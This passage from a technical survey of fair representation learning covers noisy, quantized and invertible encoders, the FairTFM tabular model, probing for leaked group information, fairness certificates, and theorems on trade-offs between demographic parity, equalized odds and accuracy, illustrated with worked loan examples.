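Kong and colleagues prove that a small true value of this measure limits how much the average score can vary with age, for a broad class of scoring rules. They also prove that the error in estimating it from a sample shrinks at a rate that does not depend on how many numbers Z contains, which matters because neural representations are long. They report better trade-offs between fairness and accuracy than the other methods they tested, including ones designed for categories. The encoder takes only X, so it never needs a new applicant's age. As with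 prototypes and LEACE, though, the guarantee covers only average scores.

### Noise and short codes

An encoder can also limit what Z contains by adding random noise. Suppose it gives everyone in A a code of 0.5 and everyone in B a code of −0.5, then adds noise. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the groups remain almost perfectly separate. With a standard deviation of 1, the total variation distance between them falls to 0.38, and with 2 it falls to 0.20. Noise blurs information about repayment just as much, so the encoder has to learn which information to protect from it.

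A variational autoencoder does this by charging for information. For each person, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in Z, and draws the number at random from that normal distribution. A decoder then reconstructs the person's features. The training loss adds the reconstruction error to a charge for departing from a standard normal distribution, which for each number is

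½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

The charge is zero if μ = 0 and σ = 1 for everyone, in which case the number contains no information about anybody.

In the version by Louizos and colleagues, both the encoder and the decoder receive S, so storing the group in Z as well does not improve the reconstruction. If the encoder used one number to store it, with μ = 1 for A, μ = −1 for B and σ = 0.5, this would add about 0.82 to each person's loss. Training therefore discourages it.

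This pressure is too weak when S and Y are associated. Training Z to predict Y can then bring group information back in. But if Y is left out of training, the encoder may discard information about the outcome along with the group. Louizos and colleagues therefore trained with Y and added the MMD penalty, multiplied by a weight β. In the hospital data, the codes learned without this penalty contained age information that both a linear and a nonlinear predictor could detect. With the penalty, only the nonlinear predictor did better than chance. They also found that the randomly drawn codes hid the group better than the means μ. The bank would need S for every new applicant, because the encoder takes it as an input.

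Another test of the method used photographs of 38 people lit from five directions, where the task was to identify the person and hide the lighting. A linear model's accuracy in predicting the lighting fell from 96% to 57%, and accuracy in identifying the person rose from 78% to 85%. Hiding an attribute that is irrelevant to the task can therefore improve predictions. In the census data, by contrast, sex and income each help to predict the other.

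Designers can keep the noisy encoder and change the group penalty. *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* uses an adversary instead of MMD. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) describes a method that directly penalizes the mutual information between Z and S, the amount of information one gives about the other. The researchers who proposed this method found adversarial training unnecessary and sometimes counterproductive.

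A stricter form of compression allows only a fixed number of different codes. A quantized encoder replaces the network's output with the nearest entry in a finite list, and a binary encoder outputs a string of bits. A string of m bits can hold at most m bits of information, so a short code has to discard most of a person's details. But membership in one of two groups takes up at most one bit, so even a one-bit code could reveal it by giving a 1 to everyone in A and a 0 to everyone in B.

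Shortening the code is therefore not enough to remove the group from it. One option is to give the decoder S separately, so that encoding the group does not improve the reconstruction. Another is to add one of the penalties above. Raising the weight on code length removes information about both the group and the outcome, whereas raising the weight on a group penalty targets information about the group. The encoder can take X alone as input, and the owner then needs S only for training.

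A short code lets the owner calculate the total variation distance by counting how often each code occurs in each group. Three bits give only eight codes, and the distance is half the sum of the eight absolute differences between the proportions in the two groups. Counting soon becomes impractical as codes get longer, because 20 bits allow more than a million codes, most of which would hardly occur in the data.

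### Invertible maps onto one distribution

Noise and short codes hide the group by losing information. A normalizing flow is a neural network whose input can be recovered exactly from its output, so it loses no information. The owner trains a separate flow for each group so that both groups' outputs have the same distribution.

In an earlier example, a feature had a mean of 0 in both groups but a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 2 in the second. The flows f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x/2 give both groups a standard normal distribution, so Z is independent of S, and they preserve the order within each group. Feldman and colleagues' repair does this for one feature at a time, but a flow can transform many continuous features jointly, which also removes group information that exists only in their combinations.

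What goes in is X and S, since S determines which flow to use, and the bank therefore needs S for every new applicant. The penalty is a distance between the two groups' distributions of Z. Because a flow is invertible, the program can calculate how densely each group's codes lie around any point z:

p(z | s) = p_X(f_s⁻¹(z) | s) × |det J_s(z)|.

The first factor is the density of the original features at the point that the flow maps to z. The second, the determinant of the inverse flow's matrix of derivatives, corrects for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space. In the example, f₂ halves all distances, so the density doubles. The program can compare the groups' densities without an adversary, but it needs an estimate of the original features' density, and errors in that estimate carry over to Z.

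Matching the distributions does not determine which people get the same code. If the feature is income, f₂(x) = −x/2 also produces a standard normal distribution, but it gives the highest earners in the second group the codes of the lowest earners in the first. Both versions satisfy demographic parity but, as with prototypes, the prediction loss favours the sensible one.

Because the flows are invertible, anyone who has them and knows a person's group can recover that person's original features from the codes. The codes can hide S from a vendor who does not already know it, but they do not keep the rest of the record private.

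### One model for many tables and attributes

The methods described so far train a new encoder for each dataset and each protected attribute. Kenfack and colleagues trained one model, FairTFM, to work on tables it has never seen. It is a tabular foundation model: a user supplies rows with known outcomes as context, and the model predicts the outcomes for new rows without further training. A bank, for example, would supply records of past customers and mark sex as the attribute to hide. Each time the bank used the model, it would need to know the sex of those past customers, but not of the applicant it is scoring.

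The training data were 300,000 synthetic tables, each with 150 rows and six features. For each table, the training program

1. removed one feature at random, declared it to be S, and sorted it into categories if it was continuous;
2. divided the rows into context rows, for which the model received Y and S, and query rows, for which both were hidden;
3. trained one part of the model to predict Y for the query rows and another to predict S, with gradient reversal between the second part and the shared encoder.

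A weight λ multiplies the loss for predicting S. Any feature could be the protected attribute in one table and an ordinary predictor in another, so the model had to learn to suppress whichever attribute the context rows indicated.

The main test covered 120 tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, one for each combination of five outcomes (such as income and employment), three protected attributes (sex, race and age) and eight US states. Kenfack and colleagues compared FairTFM with four standard methods, two leading tabular models (TabPFNv2.5 and TabICLv2) and FairPFN, which aims at a causal notion of fairness. The table gives averages for some of them, with the gaps in percentage points.

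| Model | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5 | 77.0% | 12.1 | 9.8 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 74.4% | 11.6 | 9.7 |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| FairPFN | 69.0% | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 7.7 | 6.5 |
| FairTFM, λ = 10 | 71.1% | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 5.9 | 2.5 |

FairTFM is 4 to 8 points less accurate than TabPFNv2.5, partly because its architecture is much simpler. Kenfack and colleagues also trained a model with the same basic design, data and training budget as FairTFM but no fairness components. On the ten tasks for which they tracked both, this model and the λ = 0.7 version of FairTFM ended with very similar accuracy, and FairTFM had smaller gaps.

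They ran 12 further tasks on six other datasets, where they also retrained XGBoost for each task with the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues. With λ = 0.7, FairTFM had a smaller selection gap than the fairest retrained version (4.9 points against 6.2) but lower accuracy (75.2% against 77.7%). On income data from Alabama with age as the protected attribute, the retrained methods had better trade-offs between accuracy and the gaps in error rates. FairTFM's main advantage is convenience, since the comparison on the 12 tasks took 1,188 rounds of retraining and FairTFM needed none.

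Kenfack and colleagues also used FairTFM purely as an encoder, passing its internal codes for the Alabama data to other classifiers. With sex as the protected attribute and XGBoost as the classifier, the codes gave better trade-offs than the 2013 prototypes. The Correlation Remover worked well with logistic regression but made XGBoost's decisions much less fair, consistent with the earlier example of the adjusted loan scores.

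Kenfack and colleagues define a fair representation as one that is independent of S among people with the same outcome, which corresponds to equalized odds. But the part of the model that predicts S does not receive the query rows' outcomes, so by Madras and colleagues' reasoning, its training objective corresponds to demographic parity instead.

To measure how much group information was left, Kenfack and colleagues trained probes on the codes for the Alabama data and averaged the results over sex, race and age. The AUC for predicting the attribute was 0.783 from the original features, 0.746 from the twin's codes and 0.542 from FairTFM's codes with λ = 25, which is close to guessing. The AUC for predicting income was 0.823 from the twin's codes and 0.805 from FairTFM's, but FairTFM's figure is for λ = 0.7, so it does not show how much useful information remains when the attribute is almost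 hidden. The paper calls these tests linear probes, yet it names XGBoost, a nonlinear method, as the probing model. If the probes were linear, the 0.542 would be much weaker evidence that the attribute is hidden, because a linear probe cannot detect group information in a form like the two matching coins.

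## How group information survives and how to test for it

A representation can pass the test used in its own training and still reveal the group. The adversary may miss information that another model can find, and some encoders do not remove any information. A vendor can train any model on the codes, so the data owner needs a separate check. The usual check is a probe, a model trained from scratch to predict S from the finished codes Z. Any group information left in Z is called leakage.

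### When the adversary misses the group

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained an encoder on Twitter messages. A classifier used its codes to predict whether a message had contained positive or negative emojis. An adversary used the same codes to predict whether the message's writer used African-American or Standard American English, a stand-in for race. Half of the messages came from each group, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

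After 50 rounds of training, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, which suggested that the codes no longer contained the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new network of the same design on the same data. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% with 166,000 messages that the encoder had not seen in training. Adversarial training had removed some of the information, since a probe reached 64.5% on codes from an encoder trained without an adversary. In three other combinations of task and attribute, the adversaries ended between 50% and 54%, and the new networks reached 57% to 63%.

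The new network was no larger than the adversary, so size cannot explain the difference. A more likely reason is that an adversary has to learn from codes that keep changing. In an extreme case, group A's codes are all near 1, group B's are all near −1, and the adversary has learned that positive codes mean A. If the encoder then swaps the signs, the adversary is wrong about everyone until it relearns. Over many swaps its accuracy could average 50%, even though the codes always reveal everyone's group. A probe does not have this problem because it is trained after the encoder has stopped changing.

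Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, heavier adversarial weights and several adversaries at once. Each helped somewhat, but none removed all the group information. With the heaviest weights, the encoder stopped learning the main task.

Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, found a similar result in biological data. They trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity while trying to hide attributes such as sex, tissue type and the study that supplied the sample. They updated the adversary five times per training step to keep it strong, but a logistic regression could still recover considerable information about these attributes. Increasing the adversarial weight usually, but not always, reduced the amount recovered.

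Paul and colleagues mention limited adversary capacity as one possible reason. But their adversary had several layers, and logistic regression is much simpler, so a larger adversary might not have helped much.

### Why a one-to-one encoder loses nothing

A better adversary is also no use if the encoder cannot discard information. Cerrato and colleagues prove that if an encoder is one-to-one, meaning that different features always produce different codes, then

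I(Z; S) = I(X; S),

where I is mutual information. To see why, write it in terms of entropy H, which measures uncertainty:

I(X; S) = H(X) + H(S) − H(X, S).

A one-to-one encoder only renames the values of X, so replacing X with Z changes none of the three terms. Someone with a complete lookup table could convert every code back into the original features and predict S as well as they could from X.

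Many components of neural encoders are one-to-one, meaning they never give the same output for two different inputs. A layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies an activation function, and common activation functions such as tanh are one-to-one. If the whole encoder is one-to-one, it keeps all the information about S, whatever fairness penalty is used in training.

In the earlier example of two matching coins, an applicant belongs to group A if the features f₁ and f₂ match and to group B if they differ. Suppose an encoder compresses both features into one number, z = f₁ + 0.001 f₂.

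| Group | f₁ | f₂ | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.001 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |

All four codes are different, so z still determines the group, but the information is now hard to extract. Both groups have an average code of 0.5005, so a logistic regression would learn nothing (this is linear guardedness again). If the owner rounded the codes to two decimal places, the group information would disappear. Cerrato and colleagues make the same distinction when they note that a probe may do worse on Z than on X even when both contain the same information.

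The example also shows why this information is hard to remove by training. The group can be determined from z whenever the weight on f₂ is not exactly zero. Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.001 therefore leaves the mutual information unchanged, so its gradient is zero and cannot guide the encoder's training. Cerrato and colleagues note that when features are discrete, mutual information can take only finitely many values, so it changes in jumps.

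They also state that the theorem holds when Z has fewer dimensions than X. This is correct for a finite set of records with generic weights, because two records then get the same code only if the weights satisfy an exact equation, which is very unlikely. However, the result can be trivial in a finite dataset. If every record is unique, perhaps because it contains a random customer number, X determines S for everyone in the dataset, and so does Z. This does not help a vendor predict a new applicant's group.

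The claim fails when continuous features are compressed into fewer dimensions. Suppose f₁ and f₂ are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of f₁ is 0 in both groups, and the mean of f₂ is 1 in A and −1 in B. The total variation distance between the groups is 0.68. If z = f₁ + 0.1 f₂, many combinations of f₁ and f₂ give the same z, and the distance falls to 0.08. In the coin example, by contrast, a weight of only 0.001 preserved all the information.

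The theorem also does not cover encoders that merge or blur codes, such as the quantized and noisy ones in the previous section, or encoders that use the common ReLU activation, which turns negative numbers into zero. Even ordinary computer arithmetic has limited precision, so a function that should only approach 1 eventually returns exactly 1. Cerrato and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new method explain how its encoder reduces information about S.

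### An attack on eight methods

To see whether this matters in practice, Cerrato and colleagues tried to predict group membership from the representations that eight methods produced on six datasets: reoffending in Florida, census incomes, bank marketing, German credit, and newer income data from Alaska and Hawaii. They chose those two states because race seemed to have a complex relationship with the other features there. Automated software predicted race much better than linear models did.

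For each method and dataset, they

1. split the data at random 15 times, with two thirds for training and one third for testing;
2. tried 100 settings on each split, with three training runs per setting, and kept the one that best predicted Y without any fairness penalty;
3. retrained the model with 11 fairness weights γ, from 0 (only the task counts) to 1 (only fairness counts);
4. ran software that searches through many kinds of model for the one that best predicts S from the codes, and tested it on people from the remaining third.

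The search for settings required 8 × 6 × 15 × 100 × 3 = 216,000 model fits, most of the 225,000 they report. The attacks required another 110,000 fits, or about 14 for each set of codes.

| Method | Noise or rounding | Could the attack still predict S at high γ? |
|---|---|---|
| Random binary codes | both | mostly not |
| The same codes without randomness | rounding | mostly not |
| Variational autoencoder with an MMD penalty | noise | mostly not |
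| Variational autoencoder with an information penalty | noise | mostly not |
| Adversary with gradient reversal | neither | yes |
| Normalizing flow | neither | yes |
| Prototypes, as implemented in AIF360 | neither | yes |
| Deterministic encoder with an MMD penalty | neither | yes |

The methods' decisions did not show this difference. On most datasets, all eight had about the same trade-off between accuracy and fairness. On the Florida data, the adversarial method had the best trade-off, but the attack could still predict ethnicity from its codes.

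This is good evidence that noise or rounding helps, and the second row suggests that rounding alone can be enough. It is weaker evidence that the theorem explains the leaks, because the normalizing flow in this test leaked even though it sets one of its numbers to zero and so is not one-to-one. A version of the adversarial method with ReLU activations also leaked. The prototypes have a separate weakness, since their parity loss compares only averages. Cerrato and colleagues also chose each model's settings without the fairness penalty, which may have disadvantaged methods that need careful tuning.

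Cerrato and colleagues suggest that codes that reveal the group may still lead to fair decisions simply because the classifier is weak. When S and Y are correlated, a good predictor of Y tends to select the groups at different rates, and a poor one does so less. In the earlier table of 32 loan applicants, a bank that follows the credit score selects 75% of group A and 25% of group B. Suppose a badly trained classifier follows the score for one applicant in five and decides at random for the rest. It selects 55% of A and 45% of B, so the gap falls from 50 points to 10. Its accuracy also falls, from 75% to 55%. The codes have not changed, so a vendor with a better classifier would bring back the whole gap.

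*Provably Fair Representations* points out that a firm that cares only about accuracy has an incentive to test a representation with a weak model, report that it looks fair, and then use a stronger model.

### What a probe's accuracy proves

A probe's balanced accuracy converts directly into a gap in selection rates. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of A and B that the probe classifies correctly, so it gives both groups equal weight whatever their sizes, as the adversary's score in the previous section does.

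Suppose a vendor uses a probe to make decisions, approving everyone that the probe assigns to A. Then

balanced accuracy = ½ [P(approve | A) + P(reject | B)]

= ½ + ½ [P(approve | A) − P(approve | B)].

The last bracket is the gap in selection rates, so the gap equals twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1. The best probe therefore corresponds to the most discriminatory rule, as the best adversary did in the previous section. This probe guesses A for any code that is more common in A than in B, and B for every other code. Its balanced accuracy is one half plus half the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of codes.

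For example, the network that reached 59.7% in Elazar and Goldberg's test could have selected the two groups at rates 19 points apart.

A probe with a balanced accuracy of 55% proves that a gap of at least 10 points is possible, unless the 55% is due to chance. With 200 test subjects from each group, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so 55% is barely distinguishable from guessing. With 2,000 from each group, the standard error is only 0.8 points.

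Some papers report an AUC instead. An AUC cannot be converted exactly into a gap, but some cut-off on the probe's score must create a gap of at least the AUC minus 0.5. The average AUC for FairTFM's codes in the previous section was 0.542, so gaps averaging at least 4 percentage points were possible.

These gaps are differences, and two rates can differ by little even when one is several times the other. Suppose the groups are equally large and one rare code belongs to 2% of A and 0.5% of B. A vendor who approves only people with this code creates a gap of 1.5 percentage points, but B's selection rate is a quarter of A's, far below the four-fifths standard. *Provably Fair Representations* proves that the worst possible ratio depends on the code most strongly associated with one group, however rare that code is. If the groups are equally large and the favoured group makes up a share η of the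 people with that code, the ratio can be as low as (1 − η)/η. In this example η is 0.8, so the ratio is 0.25.

A failed probe does not prove that group information is gone, because a different model might still find it. *FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. Its method represents a face photograph with two lists of numbers, one for the task, such as recognizing a smile, and one meant to capture gender. The method adds random noise to the gender list, joins the two lists and passes the result to a classifier.

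A probe on the combined list predicted gender with a balanced accuracy of 51.7%. Tang and colleagues also tried stronger probes with three and ten hidden layers, which changed the result by less than one percentage point. But a probe on the task list alone reached 68.6%. The combined list includes the task list, and a probe can ignore the rest, so the best possible probe on the combined list must reach at least 68.6%. The possible gap is therefore at least 37 points, rather than the 3 implied by the 51.7% result. The noisy numbers probably made it harder for the probes to learn from the useful ones.

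Tang and colleagues also tested an attacker who sees the same photograph encoded repeatedly, with new noise each time. Averaging the noisy lists cancels much of the noise. The attacker's balanced accuracy was 62.0% with 5 draws and 92.3% with 50, and the latter corresponds to a possible gap of 85 points. As with drawn prototypes, the owner could prevent this attack by drawing noise only once for each person.

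### Certificates that limit the gap from above

A probe shows that a gap of at least a certain size is possible. A regulator would rather have a certificate, which is a proven upper limit on the gap that any classifier can produce.

*Provably Fair Representations* gives the exact limit in terms of the best possible attack, but its experiments estimate that attack using a neural network with one hidden layer. If a better attack exists, the estimated limit is too low and some vendor can exceed it. In *FARE*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) criticize several earlier methods for the same problem. They argue that a practical certificate must hold for any classifier and any population distribution, and must be computable from a limited sample.

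Their solution is to allow only a finite number of codes. The encoder is a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of questions about their features and gives everyone in the same cell the same code. Training favours questions that separate good outcomes from bad ones but keep the groups mixed. In a small example, one code stands for people over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science.

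With k codes z₁ to z_k, the balanced accuracy of the best attack is

Σ_i P(z_i) · max[ P(A | z_i) / 2P(A), P(B | z_i) / 2P(B) ].

As with the short codes in the previous section, counting replaces the search for the best attack. Jovanović and colleagues estimate each group's share of each cell from samples and allow for error at every stage:

1. They use the training data to find limits for the size of each group.
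2. They count the groups in each cell among people whom the encoder has not seen, and calculate how large each group's true share could plausibly be.
3. They average the worst case for each cell over a third set of people, and add a margin for error in how common each cell is.
4. They double the result and subtract 1. With 95% confidence, no classifier that uses only these codes can create a larger gap.

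For example, suppose the groups are equally large overall and there are four codes with 1,000 people each. Within each code, whichever group is larger makes up 55%, so the largest gap in this sample is 10 points. At 96% confidence overall, the larger group's true share could be as high as 59% in every code, so the certificate is about 18 points. With 10,000 people per code, it would be about 13 points. If 4,000 people were spread over 50 codes instead, with the same 55% in each, the certificate would be more than 40 points. A certificate is therefore most useful when there are few codes and plenty of data.

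On the Heritage Health data, a classifier using one of their encoders reached 79.3% accuracy with a gap of 26.2 points, against a certified limit of 39.1 points. They then trained 24 other classifiers on the same codes, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all stayed below this limit. Some of the classifiers trained only for accuracy were less fair than the original one, so testing a single classifier would have underestimated how unfair decisions based on these codes could be.

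The certificates are sometimes less informative. In one test that reused codes for a new task, the measured gap was at most 20 points, but the certified upper bound was 73 points. Limiting the number of codes also lowered the best achievable accuracy by up to 1.5 points. A certificate applies only to the population the samples came from, so it may not hold if that population changes.

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* lets the user choose the maximum acceptable gap between groups and the confidence level. The method trains an encoder, then trains a separate adversary on the encoder's codes. It uses data from other people to measure how large a gap the adversary can create, and calculates an upper confidence limit on that gap. If the limit exceeds the chosen maximum, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of an encoder.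 On three datasets, it kept gaps within the maximum with the required probability. Six competing methods either exceeded the maximum at least 10% of the time or predicted less accurately.

However, the proof assumes the best possible adversary, and in practice the adversary is a trained network. The confidence level accounts only for an unlucky sample, so the guarantee, like a probe's result, may fail against a stronger attack.

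Adding noise to the codes can make estimates more reliable without restricting the encoder to a few codes. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) adds Gaussian noise, which blurs fine details like the 0.001 in the coin example. The error in the estimated limit on the gap then shrinks at a rate of n^(−1/2), so using data from four times as many people roughly halves it.

### A test for a data owner

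The following procedure combines these results. It assumes that the owner has finished training the encoder and knows S for a sample of people.

1. List exactly what the vendor will receive, and note whether the vendor can request new random draws for the same person.
2. Set aside people whose data played no part in training the encoder, and divide them into three sets: one to train the probes, one to choose between them and one for the final test.
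3. Train several kinds of probe from scratch, including a linear model, a combination of decision trees and a neural network. Try them on separate parts of the code as well as the whole, and on averages of repeated draws if the vendor could obtain them.
4. Run the same probes on the original features. If they cannot predict the group even there, their failure on the codes means little.
5. Choose the best probe and calculate its balanced accuracy on the final test set. Subtract a margin for sampling error, double the result and subtract 1. For example, a probe that reaches 56% on 2,000 people from each group shows, with 95% confidence, that a gap of at least 9 points is possible.
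6. If equalized odds is the goal, repeat the test separately among qualified and unqualified people. The results are then possible gaps in true and false positive rates.
7. If there are few enough codes, calculate a certificate. Otherwise, report the result of step 5 as a minimum and do not describe it as a limit.

### Leakage does not show that a model uses the group

A probe measures how much group information a vendor could extract from the codes, but a particular classifier may ignore that information. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that predict from a photograph whether someone has blond hair. They trained the first on 10,000 photographs in which, with 50 exceptions, the blond people were women and everyone else was a man. They trained the second on a much more balanced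 set.

They then tested both networks on blond and non-blond men and women. The biased network did much worse than the balanced one on its worst group, which suggests it was using gender as a shortcut. But a linear probe could predict gender from both networks' internal codes, with an AUC of 0.982 for the biased network and 0.972 for the balanced one. An auditor with only these two figures could not have told which network was biased.

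Results for chest radiographs were more mixed. With one network design, the AUC for predicting a patient's sex was 0.924 after biased training and 0.909 after balanced training. With another design, the AUC fell from 0.877 to 0.758. Balanced training can reduce leakage, but even the lowest of these AUCs is far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

A bank that keeps its codes to itself and uses one classifier can measure the fairness of that classifier's decisions directly, so leakage is a secondary concern. Leakage is the more relevant measure when a data owner gives codes to outside vendors, because the owner does not know what classifiers the vendors will train.

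## What hiding the group cannot guarantee

If the representation Z is independent of group membership S among the people whose data the owner used, it passes every test for leakage, and every classifier on Z selects both groups at the same rate. But if the groups' base rates differ, equal selection rates force some wrong decisions. The selection rates can also diverge when different people apply. An encoder that equalizes error rates for one outcome may not equalize them for another.

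### Unequal base rates force errors

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and 600 in group A and 400 in group B are qualified. The table shows the best result a bank can achieve if it approves half of each group.

| Group | Qualified, approved | Qualified, rejected | Unqualified, approved | Unqualified, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 100 | 0 | 400 |
| B | 400 | 0 | 100 | 500 |

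Group A has more qualified people than approvals, so the bank turns away 100 qualified people. In Group B, approvals outnumber qualified people, so the bank approves 100 of the group's 600 unqualified members. It approves no unqualified members of Group A. The error rate is 10% in each group, and the two rates add up to 20%, the difference between the base rates.

Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that no rule that satisfies demographic parity can do better. For group s, let π_s be the base rate, q_s the selection rate and e_s the share of wrong decisions.

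1. If a bank made no errors, it would approve exactly as many people as are qualified. Each error moves the number of approvals up or down by one, so |π_s − q_s| ≤ e_s.
2. The distance between the two base rates is at most the length of a route that passes through both selection rates: |π_A − π_B| ≤ |π_A − q_A| + |q_A − q_B| + |q_B − π_B|.
3. Combining these gives e_A + e_B ≥ |π_A − π_B| − |q_A − q_B|.

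Under demographic parity the last term is zero, so the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in base rates. At least one group therefore has an error rate of half that difference or more. If everyone in A is qualified and nobody in B is, the error rates add up to at least 100%, a minimum that a bank could reach by approving everybody. The proof does not depend on Z, so it covers every method that equalizes selection rates.

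The bank can still choose which group bears the errors. If it approves 60% of each group, it makes no mistakes in A and approves 200 unqualified people in B. If it approves 40%, it makes no mistakes in B and rejects 200 qualified people in A. Any rate in between also produces at least 200 errors.

A bank that minimizes its total errors will therefore make them in the smaller group. With 9,000 applicants from A and 1,000 from B, its best choice is to approve 60% of each group. It then makes 200 wrong decisions, all in B. The error rate is 2% overall but 20% in B. Zhao and Gordon warn that a low overall error rate can hide a high error rate in a minority group.

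The minimum total error is lower when the group is hidden less completely. If the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of Z is 0.05, selection rates can differ by up to 5 points, and the error rates in the example must add up to at least 15% instead of 20%.

Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on the 1994 census data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had high incomes. They trained a network to predict income, with an adversary trained to predict sex from the network's last hidden layer.

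| Weight on the adversary | Gap in selection rates | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 points | 15.7% | 27.5% |
| 1 | 11.3 points | 16.2% | 28.6% |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 16.6% | 29.5% |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 20.1% | 36.0% |

Errors rose as the gap closed, as the researchers expected. But the theorem does not explain the rise, because it requires the error rates to add up to at least 19.7% for exact parity, and they already added up to 27.5% without an adversary. A weight of 5 cut the gap from 18.9 points to 3.2 and raised the overall error by less than one point. Increasing the weight from 5 to 50 removed only another 0.4 points and raised the error much more. For comparison, predicting a low income for everyone would give perfect parity with an error of about 25%.

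Zhao and Gordon also prove that hiding the group brings the two groups' overall error rates closer together if outcomes are highly predictable and the best decision rule is nearly the same in both groups. The effect was slight in their experiment, where the error rates of men and women differed by 11.5 points without the adversary and by 11.2 points with the adversary at its highest weight.

### Costs that do not depend on base rates

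Differences in base rates are only one reason that hiding can cost accuracy. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, give a more general argument, using medical images. They distinguish features that a disease causes, such as the appearance of a skin lesion, from features that come with the group, such as skin pigmentation. There are two cases:

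- Pigmentation does not help to diagnose the disease once the lesion is known. A well-trained ordinary model then ignores pigmentation, and hiding it removes nothing.
- Pigmentation does help. Hiding it then discards useful information.

They conclude that hiding cannot remove group information without hurting the model's performance, as long as future patients come from the same population as the training data. They tested this on chest radiographs, skin images and photographs of the retina, across eleven combinations of dataset and protected attribute. In all eleven, an adversarial method left accuracy about the same or lowered it for both groups.

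One step of the proof wrongly assumes that a representation independent of the group cannot use group-related features at all. An encoder can use them to cancel the group's influence. In an earlier example, talented students chose science in one group and finance in the other, and half of each group was talented. An encoder that receives each student's group can output only whether the student chose the field that talented members of that group prefer. This output identifies every talented student, and it is independent of the group because both groups have the same share of talented students. An ordinary model might have kept both field and group in its representation, so here hiding the group removes information without making talented students harder to identify. The argument is still a good guide for encoders that receive only an image and have no such simple pattern to exploit.

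### Equal selection rates leave error rates open

In the example with base rates of 60% and 40%, the overall error rate was 10% in both groups, but the errors were of different kinds. The true positive rate was 83% in A and 100% in B, and the false positive rate was zero in A and 17% in B. The bank's decisions were the best possible under demographic parity, but they still violated equalized odds.

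Real classifiers can do much worse. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, trained networks on the census data with different fairness penalties and compared men with women. One penalty was the gap in average scores, a common way to aim for demographic parity. Their own penalty compares the whole distributions of the two groups' scores, p and q, using the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence

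−log[(∫pq)² / (∫p² ∫q²)],

which is zero only if the distributions are identical. They also tested the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 85.6% | 16.52 points | 8.43 points |
| Gap in average scores | 82.4% | 1.29 points | 20.15 points |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 83.3% | 2.42 points | 2.27 points |
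| Post-processing | 80.3% | 5.75 points | 2.12 points |

The penalty on average scores nearly removed the gap in selection rates but more than doubled the gap in true positive rates. Three other standard penalties also widened the gap in true positive rates, to between 12 and 19 points. These penalties act on scores instead of on Z, but making Z independent of group membership places the same constraint on selection rates. The harm is not inevitable, because when Liu and colleagues used race as the protected attribute, the penalty on average scores narrowed the gap in true positive rates from about 9 points to about 2.

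The Cauchy-Schwarz result does not escape the conflict, even though both gaps are small, because the last column compares only true positive rates, and equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. Suppose the bank in the 60/40 example wants to keep approving half of each group and also give both groups a true positive rate of 83%. It has to reject 67 qualified people from B and approve 67 more unqualified ones to keep B's approvals at 500. The false positive rate in B rises from 17% to 28%, while in A it stays at zero. This is the conflict that He and colleagues proved for linear scores. When base rates differ, a bank can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds only by approving qualified and unqualified people at the same rate.

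The small gap in true positive rates also depends on the cut-off. With the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty, the average scores of high-earning men and high-earning women still differed by 15 points. A vendor who moved the cut-off could therefore produce a larger gap.

### Matching the groups within each outcome

A designer can avoid the forced errors by aiming for equalized odds instead of equal selection rates. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, do this by matching the groups' distributions of Z within each outcome, the option mentioned in the first section. Let t be the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, which an exact match makes the same in both groups. The gap in selection rates is then

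|t − f| × |π_A − π_B|,

so it is never larger than the difference in base rates. A perfect classifier (t = 1, f = 0) is now possible. In the example, it would approve 600 people from A and 400 from B and make no errors. A classifier with t = 0.8 and f = 0.2 would approve 56% of A and 44% of B, and its error rate would be 20% in both groups.

Equalized odds gives both groups the same true positive rate t and false positive rate f, but their overall error rates can still differ. The group with the larger share of qualified members has proportionally more people who can be wrongly rejected and fewer who can be wrongly approved. If π_A and π_B are the qualified shares of groups A and B, their error rates differ by |π_A − π_B| × |f − (1 − t)|. For example, if π_A = 0.6, π_B = 0.4, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the error rate is 14% in A and 16% in B.

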